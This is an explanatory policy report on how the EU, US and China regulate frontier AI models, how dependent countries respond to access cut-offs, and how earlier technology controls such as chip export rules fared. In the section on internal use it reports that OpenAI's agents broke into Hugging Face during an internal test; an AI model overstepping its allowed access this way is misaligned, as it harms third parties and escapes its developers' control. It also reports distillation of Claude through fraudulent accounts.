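The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese ones. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document them, and it adds safety duties for models with "systemic risk". The law presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American and Chinese thresholds. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk if it judges the model equally capable.

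A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. It then has to evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model at release and usually have to bring in outside evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

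Developers don't need EU approval to release a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce their duties. It can demand information, test a model itself, require changes, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

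In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed delaying the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or education, by up to 16 months. The proposal can make the EU's position look softer than it is, because it did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the duties on general-purpose models.

The EU has stricter testing rules than the US federal government, and they cover a wider range of dangerous abilities than China's content assessment. Its rules on access and exports are the loosest of the three. The AI Act requires developers to protect model weights from theft, but it doesn't stop them from sending the weights to a customer in another country.

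### Hosted access in one place, weights in another

China's draft rules would control some transfers of model weights but leave access to hosted models unrestricted. The United States did nearly the opposite in June 2026, when it restricted foreign access to two hosted models but had no general licence requirement for weights. For 18 days, a French programmer had to be covered by a US licence to use Fable 5, whereas the Chinese draft would let the same programmer use any Chinese model online.

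Sending weights abroad gives up more control than hosting a model does, but a hosted model can also help an attacker or give a rival answers to copy. China's draft export rules don't require developers to watch for either. The EU's systemic-risk duties could fill part of this gap for models sold in Europe, but they don't protect people elsewhere from a service that isn't offered in Europe.

### Thresholds that miss dangerous models

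The training and size thresholds can disagree about the same model. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens,

where tokens are words or pieces of words, and active parameters are those the model uses for each token. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the 10²⁶ in the American and Chinese rules and slightly below even the EU's 10²⁵, though the model would meet China's size test.

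A model with 500 billion parameters that uses all of them and trains on 40 trillion tokens would meet the compute test, at about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, but has only a quarter of the parameters in China's size test. The draft would cover both models because a model has to meet only one of the tests, which is a good reason to use more than one. California's law would cover only the second model.

A fixed number of operations also becomes a worse measure of danger over time. Because of the falling costs that Toner describes, a dangerous ability that once took enough training to cross a threshold may eventually take far less. Developers also often keep their training totals secret, so outsiders can't easily tell who has crossed the threshold.

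China's top-ten test avoids this problem, but a model ranked ninth in March could rank eleventh in June and no longer meet the test, even though it could help an attacker just as much. A rank-based test suits a government that wants to protect a lead, but it suits one worried about a particular dangerous ability only if better models are already available to everyone.

### Exemptions for open release

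The US, China and the EU are all lenient about publishing weights. The US Diffusion rule excluded published weights altogether. China's draft exempts technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for new releases. The EU excuses developers of smaller open models from some documentation, but not those whose models pose systemic risk.

Leniency toward open models is reasonable because researchers and small companies depend on them and export law has long treated public information as free to share. But China's exemption could encourage companies to publish their models' weights. A developer that wants to install a large closed model on a foreign bank's servers would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry might take months to grant or might refuse. If the developer published the weights instead, it could get an automatic licence, and anyone, including the bank, could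 download the model.

The registration duty was already in force in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model that matched Claude Mythos 5 in the British hacking tests. The EU's duties could apply to that model if Moonshot supplies it in the EU. But an order to withdraw the model would not affect existing copies.

### Models that never leave the laboratory

Most of these rules start to apply when a developer offers a model to someone else. China's 2023 rules exclude models that companies don't offer to the public, and the US executive order provides for voluntary review before release. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but a developer may have to notify the Commission during training. Companies that signed the code have also agreed to assess risks throughout development.

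A developer can therefore use a powerful model internally for months with little outside supervision. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any rule on public release would have applied. This gap will matter more as companies use unreleased models for more of their own research, because they could then gain most of a model's value without releasing it.

California's law goes further than the federal order by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the state learns only what the developers have found, and the law gives it no power to test the models or stop developers from using them.

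## How do countries that depend on foreign AI respond?

Most countries have no company that can build a frontier model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the 50 top-ranked general-purpose models all come from the United States and China, which together control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI. People elsewhere mostly use these models through hosted services, so a foreign company or government can cut them off. The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 showed them how quickly that can happen.

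### Chokepoints

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why such dependence gives some states power over others. Global networks for money and information tend to develop hubs that most traffic passes through. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or monitor the traffic (the "panopticon effect").

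To cut other countries off, a state also needs domestic institutions that can order companies to do it. The United States and its allies could cut a country's banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange transfers. The United States had similar influence over the internet's largest companies but no institution that could make them exclude other countries, so it used its position mainly for surveillance. The oil market has no central hub like SWIFT because it has many sellers.

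Hosted AI depends on a few providers, and the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic showed that the US government can cut off access to one. Providers can also see what their customers ask. Published weights remove both powers because countries can run the models themselves.

Using a chokepoint encourages other states to leave the network. In Farrell and Newman's account, states stay only while they gain more than they lose. After Washington moved to cut the Chinese firm ZTE off from its suppliers, Beijing appears to have reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. China seems to have made progress in reducing that reliance. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Huawei chips. Farrell and Newman see the departure of allies as a greater threat to American power, because allies are the most able to build alternatives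 and may control hubs of their own. In AI, for example, the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips.

A country or company can also prepare to leave without leaving. Take a hospital network that gains 10 units of value a year by using an American frontier model instead of an open-weight one. A sudden cut-off would cost it 100 units, or 20 if it had a tested open-weight fallback, which costs 4 a year to maintain. If p is the chance of a cut-off in any year, its choices are worth:

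| Choice | Value per year |
|---|---|
| Frontier model only | 10 − 100p |
| Frontier model with a fallback | 6 − 20p |
| Open-weight model only | 0 |

The network should use the frontier model alone if p is below 5%, add a fallback if p is between 5% and 30%, and give up the frontier model only if p is above 30%. One use of the chokepoint may therefore lead many customers to buy a fallback but few to leave. However, customers who buy a fallback will find it easier to leave the next time, because they will already know how to run it.

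### GPS and its rivals

The possibility of losing access to GPS was enough to make other powers develop their own satellite navigation systems. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that Russia responded by reviving its own system, GLONASS, and China by building BeiDou. Europe built Galileo even though it had been allied with the United States for decades. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars.

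These systems did not replace GPS. Most phones now use several of them at once, much as the hospital network keeps its frontier model and adds a fallback. But frontier AI is harder to duplicate than GPS was, because a model that matches the frontier this year will probably be behind next year, while an accurate satellite system remains useful for decades.

### Reactions in June 2026

G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but also said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government suddenly cut off access. He asked for continued access, but also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give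 chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext.

Other politicians put more emphasis on building their own systems. The French and German governments called for AI sovereignty at a Paris technology fair (Davies 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat responded to the American order, which was issued for security reasons, by criticising regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

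The EU was already trying to reduce its dependence. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the European Commission proposed a package that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. It estimated the total investment at €422 billion over a decade but had not settled who would pay. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong sovereignty standard. Euronews (2026) reported that European governments still disagreed about how far to go and how much to spend, although the suspension had probably strengthened their resolve.

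The order also undercut American efforts to sell AI abroad. *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker* (Omaar, 2025) recounts how, in 2025, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios promised Asian and Pacific governments "AI sovereignty" through packages of American technology. Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) said improvised decisions about access had weakened that offer.

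### Selling freedom from export controls

Foreign developers quickly used the order to promote their models. Z.ai gave subscribers GLM-5.2 the day after the order and published the weights on 16 June, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026). The model's Hugging Face page advertises "no regional limits, technical access without borders".

*Sakana Fugu*, an announcement from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, promises "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". That promise goes too far, because Fugu gets its results partly by sending work to other companies' models. If one supplier disappears, Fugu can switch to another, but Sakana left out Fable 5 and Mythos Preview because they were not publicly available. An order covering every leading American model would presumably make Fugu worse too.

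Graylin and Rosenwasser say in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that the timing of these launches was no coincidence. Sakana told reporters that its timing was "entirely coincidental", according to The Next Web's *A Tokyo startup and a Beijing security firm just launched AI tools* (2026). Models like GLM-5.2 take a long time to train, so the order can't be why it exists, though it may have affected its launch date and slogan. Sakana's co-founder Ren Ito also said that American models "remain important to Asia".

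The Chinese firm 360 Security presented a tool for finding software flaws as a rival to Mythos. The firm reported that the tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese authorities had confirmed 105. The firm's founder conceded that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind American ones in basic ability.

Some governments have built on the weights of Chinese models instead of waiting for a domestic frontier model. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Singapore's national model, the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think and a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, all based on Alibaba's Qwen.

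### How widely people use Chinese open models

The available figures measure different things. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever model a developer chooses. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks only open models, and *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the models that appear in research papers on language models.

| What the figure measures | Chinese share | What it leaves out |
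|---|---|---|
| Text processed by the top models on OpenRouter, 2026 (Graylin and Rosenwasser) | About 61%, up from under 2% in late 2024 | Customers who go directly to a developer |
| Text processed by open models on OpenRouter (*The ATOM Report*) | Over 70%, up from 2.8% 14 months earlier | All closed models |
| New adaptations of open models, February 2026 (*The ATOM Report*) | 70%, up from 10% in November 2023 | How much anyone uses the adaptations |
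| Open-weight use in papers that rely on one model family (*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*) | 60.5% | Closed models and use outside research |

OpenRouter is small. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates the company's annual revenue at $140 million in July 2026, while The Next Web puts Anthropic's at more than $47 billion in May. Customers presumably spend more through OpenRouter than it keeps as revenue, but they are mostly developers who want to switch between models, so they aren't typical of the market.

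Its figures also measure tokens rather than spending. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that in January Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored 47 on the same index of abilities. If those prices were typical of Chinese and non-Chinese models respectively, a 61% share of tokens for Chinese models would be about 28% of spending.

James Lewis, of the Washington think tank CEPA, writes that China already has a larger share of the global AI market than the United States. He gives no source, and none of these figures shows this, though they do show that Chinese models dominate among open models. Much of their growth came before June, so low prices and permissive licences explain it better than the order against Anthropic does.

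Using a Chinese model doesn't always reduce dependence. A company can avoid relying on a foreign host by running DeepSeek's weights on its own computers, but people who use DeepSeek's app depend on a Chinese host instead of an American one. Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) reports that the app had more than 125 million downloads and was at one point the most downloaded app in 140 markets.

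### What a country can afford

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that almost no country can train frontier models. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and they expect it to pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, a leading British public supercomputer, uses about 5 megawatts.

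Matching an older model costs much less than developing it did, because better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that takes $1 billion of computing to train today would take about $125 million worth to match in two years, even if chips didn't improve. A determined country can build a model as capable as last year's, but its adversaries may have a more capable one by then.

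Even the richest national programmes depend on foreign technology. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024, but it relies on American chips and has accepted limits on cooperation with China. About 70% of the national projects in one index have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A national data centre that runs on American chips may protect a country if it loses access to a hosted model, but the country could still lose its supply of new chips.

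Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper kinds of control, with rough costs:

| What a country can do | Indicative cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models on domestic hardware for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a hosted model |
| Control sensitive data and gain the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal work | Foreign access to data |
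| Adapt open-weight models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by large companies |
| Test models independently and train skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use models |

Downloading a model's weights is easier than running the model. GLM-5.2 takes up 1.51 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store weights locally, buy enough hardware to run them, and regularly practise switching to them. They also want organisations to have at least two other suppliers, preferably in different producer countries.

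An older model can do much of the work of cyber defence, such as sorting security logs or deciding which flaws to patch first. It may be less useful against attackers who have a better one, so access to frontier models would still be valuable. Woodward and Rogoyski think countries have to negotiate for that access by seeking published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They also think basic security would almost certainly protect a country with little money more than training a model would.

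Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, questioned whether Europe should race at all. She told Nolan that closing a gap of a few percentage points might not justify the cost, and she favours smaller, more efficient models. Such models are a sensible choice for most public services but less so for defending against the best hacking models, because models with similar scores on general tests can differ widely in hacking ability.

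### If Beijing restricts open models

Countries that rely on Chinese weights are assuming that Chinese developers will keep publishing them. China's October draft would still allow this, but Beijing could tighten the rules later. Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add little to its 2023 rules to control who receives new models. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could change course if, for example, someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese interests. They cite a July article by the Peterson Institute for International Economics on the "Mythos saga".

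After such a change, a country would still have the weights it had already stored, but they would become outdated. If the best open models are four to eight months behind the frontier when the releases stop, a country that gets nothing new for a year will be 16 to 20 months behind, provided the frontier keeps moving at the same pace. Open models from other countries could narrow that gap. A stored copy therefore protects a country well against a cut-off of weeks, like the one in June, but much less against one that lasts years.

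The US government could also make Chinese open models harder to get. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, American officials accused the company of distilling Fable 5, which it denied, and suggested limits on Chinese models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models*. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies publicly defended open weights, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued against them in Washington.

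An American ban wouldn't bind a French hospital running its own copy of an open model. It could affect a hospital that rents an open model from an American cloud company as a fallback, because the US government would then have power over both the fallback and the hospital's main supplier.

### When lost trust is a price worth paying

Cutting off foreign access may still be justified in some cases. If a model could help someone cause a disaster, preventing that would be worth a good deal of resentment among allies. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the June order, accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile group real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems if the model's safeguards failed.

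Withholding a model also keeps rivals from studying it. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that leading models were beginning to give a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it could do. But he gave this as one reason China has more motive to steal American AI, so withholding a model works only if its developer can protect the weights.

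Lewis thinks the government overstated the danger. He counts at least four other countries with hacking abilities at or near the American level and concludes that the order denied China very little. His objection is reasonable when applied to skilled government hackers but less convincing for criminals, who may gain far more from a model that does the difficult work for them.

The case for denying access also depends on how long the denial lasts and whom it affects. Keeping Mythos 5 from the public gained about five months against one kind of attack, while distrust of American suppliers could last for years, as it did with GPS. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that Washington may have had legitimate security grounds but that the way it intervened put its influence at risk. Much of the distrust was avoidable. Washington could have given allies notice and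 exempted their hospitals and cyber-defence agencies, which would have weakened security only slightly if those users were trustworthy.

The United States also has a safety reason to use the power rarely. Each use encourages customers to move to models that it can't switch off and that nobody monitors. If an American model later turned out to be dangerous, the government could still withdraw it, but more people would already have the skills and hardware to run the open model closest to it in capability.

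## How did earlier technology controls fare?

Governments tried to stop other technologies from spreading long before they turned to frontier models. Results varied widely across five cases: US limits on encryption in the 1990s, an international agreement on spyware, Italy's ban on ChatGPT, US controls on AI chips, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Only the Montreal Protocol clearly achieved its goal.

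### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the US government put strong encryption in the same legal category as weapons and limited its sale abroad to keep adversaries from communicating in secret. For much of the 1990s, companies could generally export mass-market software only with keys of up to 40 bits, while Americans could get 128-bit versions.

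A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 idle computers to find the right one in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

The rule bound American exporters but not foreign programmers, who could read the same academic papers. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. American programs also reached other countries. The export rules didn't cover books, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe rebuilt the encryption program PGP by scanning its printed source code. American companies complained about lost sales, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the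 restrictions.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed, which is fair when applied to determined adversaries. But many people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, so the controls probably kept a lot of ordinary traffic readable for several years. They also did damage long after they ended. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites and browsers still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could trick them into using one.

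Frontier models are harder to reproduce than encryption software. A good programmer can write an encryption program from a published description, while a rival developer needs months and a lot of hardware to match a leading model. Restricting a model can therefore delay rivals in a way the encryption rules never could. This difference disappears once someone publishes the model's weights, because people can then copy the model as easily as they copied PGP.

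### Spyware after 2013

Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 states coordinate their export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses. In 2013 its members added spyware to their control lists. Each member still writes its own rules and grants its own licences, and none can veto another's exports.

Defining spyware was difficult. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence just to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its software. The members narrowed the definition in 2017, but the United States did not adopt its rule until 2021. Anthropic's classifiers have the same difficulty telling a penetration tester from a criminal.

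The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) points out that some states never joined the arrangement and others enforced it only loosely. The think tank mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up subsidiaries across borders to get around any one country's controls. For example, the Israeli vendor QuaDream set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers after export controls restricted its sales to them. Investors' money also crosses borders, which makes it hard to tell who owns a vendor.

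This is good evidence that vendors evaded the rules, but it doesn't measure how much spyware they would have sold if there had been no rules. Opening a subsidiary is also much easier than moving a whole company, so the study doesn't show that strict rules drive developers abroad.

A spyware company can operate from an ordinary office, whereas a frontier developer needs huge data centres. With AI, it is mostly customers who use foreign subsidiaries. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore-based subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having likely ties to China's military, but US export law did not stop their subsidiaries from buying the services.

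False accounts are another way to get around rules about who can be a customer. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. That averages about 1,200 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts could pass for busy ordinary users.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much data to train its models, told users too little, and didn't check their ages. OpenAI blocked visitors from Italy. ChatGPT remained available in neighbouring countries, so people in Italy could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be somewhere else.

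In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used hourly records from the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Italians also used tools for bypassing internet blocks more, judging by Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

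The increased use of such tools suggests that many people evaded the ban, but the recovery in output doesn't show how many programmers did, because some may have gone back to working without ChatGPT. The 50% fall is also less certain than it looks. In a later study of more than 36,000 programmers, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

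The ban led OpenAI to publish more information about its use of data, give Europeans a way to object to that use, and add an age check. The authority let ChatGPT return on 28 April. Like the 2026 order against Anthropic, the ban was more effective at pressuring one company than at blocking users.

Italy's experience is weak evidence about how well stricter checks would work. A VPN can get around a block based on location, but not a host's demand for identity documents. The authority was also trying to protect Italians' data, so it didn't need to stop every determined user. A government worried about a model that can break into power grids would have to worry most about those users.

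### How the chip controls work

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips if their manufacturers rely on American technology. This matters because Nvidia designs most leading AI chips in the United States but has them manufactured in Taiwan.

The first rules set limits on a chip's speed and its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker versions for China. The department tightened the limits in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply.

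The United States couldn't control chipmaking equipment alone. The Dutch company ASML and Japanese firms such as Nikon make the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, and Japan also supplies other essential tools. If American toolmakers alone had stopped selling, China could have bought many of the machines it needed from their foreign competitors. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licence requirements in 2023. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes both countries as unwilling participants that still resist parts of the American approach, including restrictions on what their own citizens may do.

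The equipment controls seem to have had a large effect. Epoch AI estimates that China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as its Taiwanese rival TSMC, and expects that gap to last until at least 2030. China is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. In 2026, Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, was on course to produce about 1.5 million, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million.

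Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Epoch AI compares total computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to the power of one H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much. Even that depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

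### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers can get chips into China despite the controls. In written testimony to the House science committee, Allen said he found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him it was under way by early 2024. Smugglers buy chips through shell companies in other countries and may relabel the shipments as tea or toys. Some have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection.

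*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, but the number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power, but about 3% of the world's.

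Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It added up public allegations of missing or diverted chips, adjusting for false reports and undetected cases, and separately estimated how much Chinese resellers were selling. The allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. If all of them are true and investigators noticed 80% of the smuggling, the total would be about 375,000. If they noticed only 10%, it would be 3 million. Epoch AI considers both detection rates possible, which is why its range is wide. The CNAS figure provides only limited support for Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI's resale estimate uses parts of the CNAS method.

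Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, but trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

Enforcement has been weak. CNAS estimates that chip smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double what the Commerce Department's BIS spent enforcing all export controls in a year. Chinese law doesn't help, since selling these chips inside China is legal.

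Chinese companies could also legally rent the same chips in another country's data centres. BIS closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than the tens of thousands that frontier training takes.

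The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS took four years to respond as smuggling and chip rental spread to other countries, and it is too early to tell how well the new rule works.

### Washington relaxes, Beijing refuses

American policy on chip sales has changed direction several times, and China has increasingly added restrictions of its own:

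| Date | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, cutting off sales | Still allows imports |
| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Restricts H20 imports soon afterwards |
| January 2026 | Considers sales of the stronger H200 case by case | Restricts H200 imports |
| August 2026 | Keeps the H200 policy | Allows the first small deliveries |
| November 2026 | Tightens the rules on rented chips | Still withholds approval for large imports |

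The three-month stop on H20 sales in 2025 gave smugglers an opportunity. Epoch AI cites a *Financial Times* report that they brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July.

The H200 is a much better chip, and President Trump agreed to allow its sale to China after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive. Under the arrangement, the US government collected a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan. But Li (2026) reported in July, in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, that hardly any had arrived. When China approved the first deliveries in August, most of each company's allowance still had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

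Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November, waiting for Beijing's approval. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter, but it has stopped shipping them and hasn't explained why.

Since an H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, the chips in Hong Kong have about two thirds as much as Huawei's expected output for 2026. That is also close to Epoch AI's middle estimate for all the computing power smuggled through 2025. US law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips had already passed the American controls. Beijing kept them out because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even though those companies need more computing power.

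China's chip shortage in late 2026 is therefore partly its own choice. The American controls still matter, because Washington continues to withhold Nvidia's newer and much stronger chips. But any estimate of their effect should exclude the chips that China could have had and turned away.

### Did the chip controls work?

Critics of the controls mostly judge them by the quality of China's models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smugglers evade them and developers can improve models with better methods instead of more hardware. It cites DeepSeek, which released a strong model for far less than its American competitors spent. The short capability lags support this view. Four years after the first controls, Kimi K3.1 Pro could attack the British institute's test networks about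 as well as Claude Mythos 5.

The Cairo Review also argues that the controls have disrupted the chip industry, provoked China into restricting exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, and made it harder to agree with China on AI safety. It puts the cost to industry at hundreds of billions of dollars but doesn't show how it reached that figure.

Supporters point to China's large gap in computing capacity. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest AI data centres in China. They estimated its power supply from the rooftop cooling equipment, and from that estimated that it could hold about 81,000 H100-equivalents (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in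 Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028.

China appears to have the buildings and electricity for many more good chips than it has, so these are probably not its main problem. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts the capacity of China's data centres at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States, though these totals include data centres that do no AI work.

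Both sides can be right because they measure different things. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (spring 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States kept a large lead in computing power. The prediction about computing power was right, but Chinese models still trail by months.

A rough calculation shows how surprising the combination is. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months, a developer with *k* times less computing power should reach that result about

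8 × log₂(k) months

later. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, which would imply a lag of about 30 months. The measured lags of four to eight months correspond to a disadvantage of only 1.4 to 2 times.

Part of the explanation is that a developer doesn't need all of the country's chips to train one model. Chinese companies can also combine several sites, rent chips abroad and use smuggled ones. They also learn from published research and, in some cases, from distillation. A chip shortage matters more for work that constantly needs a lot of computing, such as serving hundreds of millions of users, running large numbers of AI agents or trying many research ideas at once.

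The controls have therefore done more to limit how much AI China can run than to keep any particular ability out of Chinese models. That is a real success for a government that wants to stay ahead in the total amount of AI work its economy and armed forces can do. But a government that wants to stop criminals from obtaining a model that breaks into networks gains a few months at most, because a published model needs far fewer chips to run than to develop.

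Nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if the controls had never existed. Even Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources, and DeepSeek might have done better still with more chips. But the shortage also gave Chinese developers a strong reason to make their methods more efficient and gave Beijing a reason to support Huawei.

The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that loosening the controls could still make a large difference. It calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home before 2028 or 2029. That is plausible, because three million H200s would have more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year. But the estimate depends on Beijing letting the chips in.

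Chip controls are a poor guide to how well controls on models would work, because someone who smuggles one copy of a model's weights can make as many more as they like. With chips, smuggling another 1,000 costs as much as smuggling the first 1,000 and carries a new risk of arrest.

### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1980s manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Scientists had found that these gases destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required members to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later amendments required them to stop almost completely.

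Countries that stayed outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else. The treaty prevented this by requiring members to stop importing CFCs from non-members and, a few years later, to stop exporting CFCs to them. Members also had to stop importing from non-members products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

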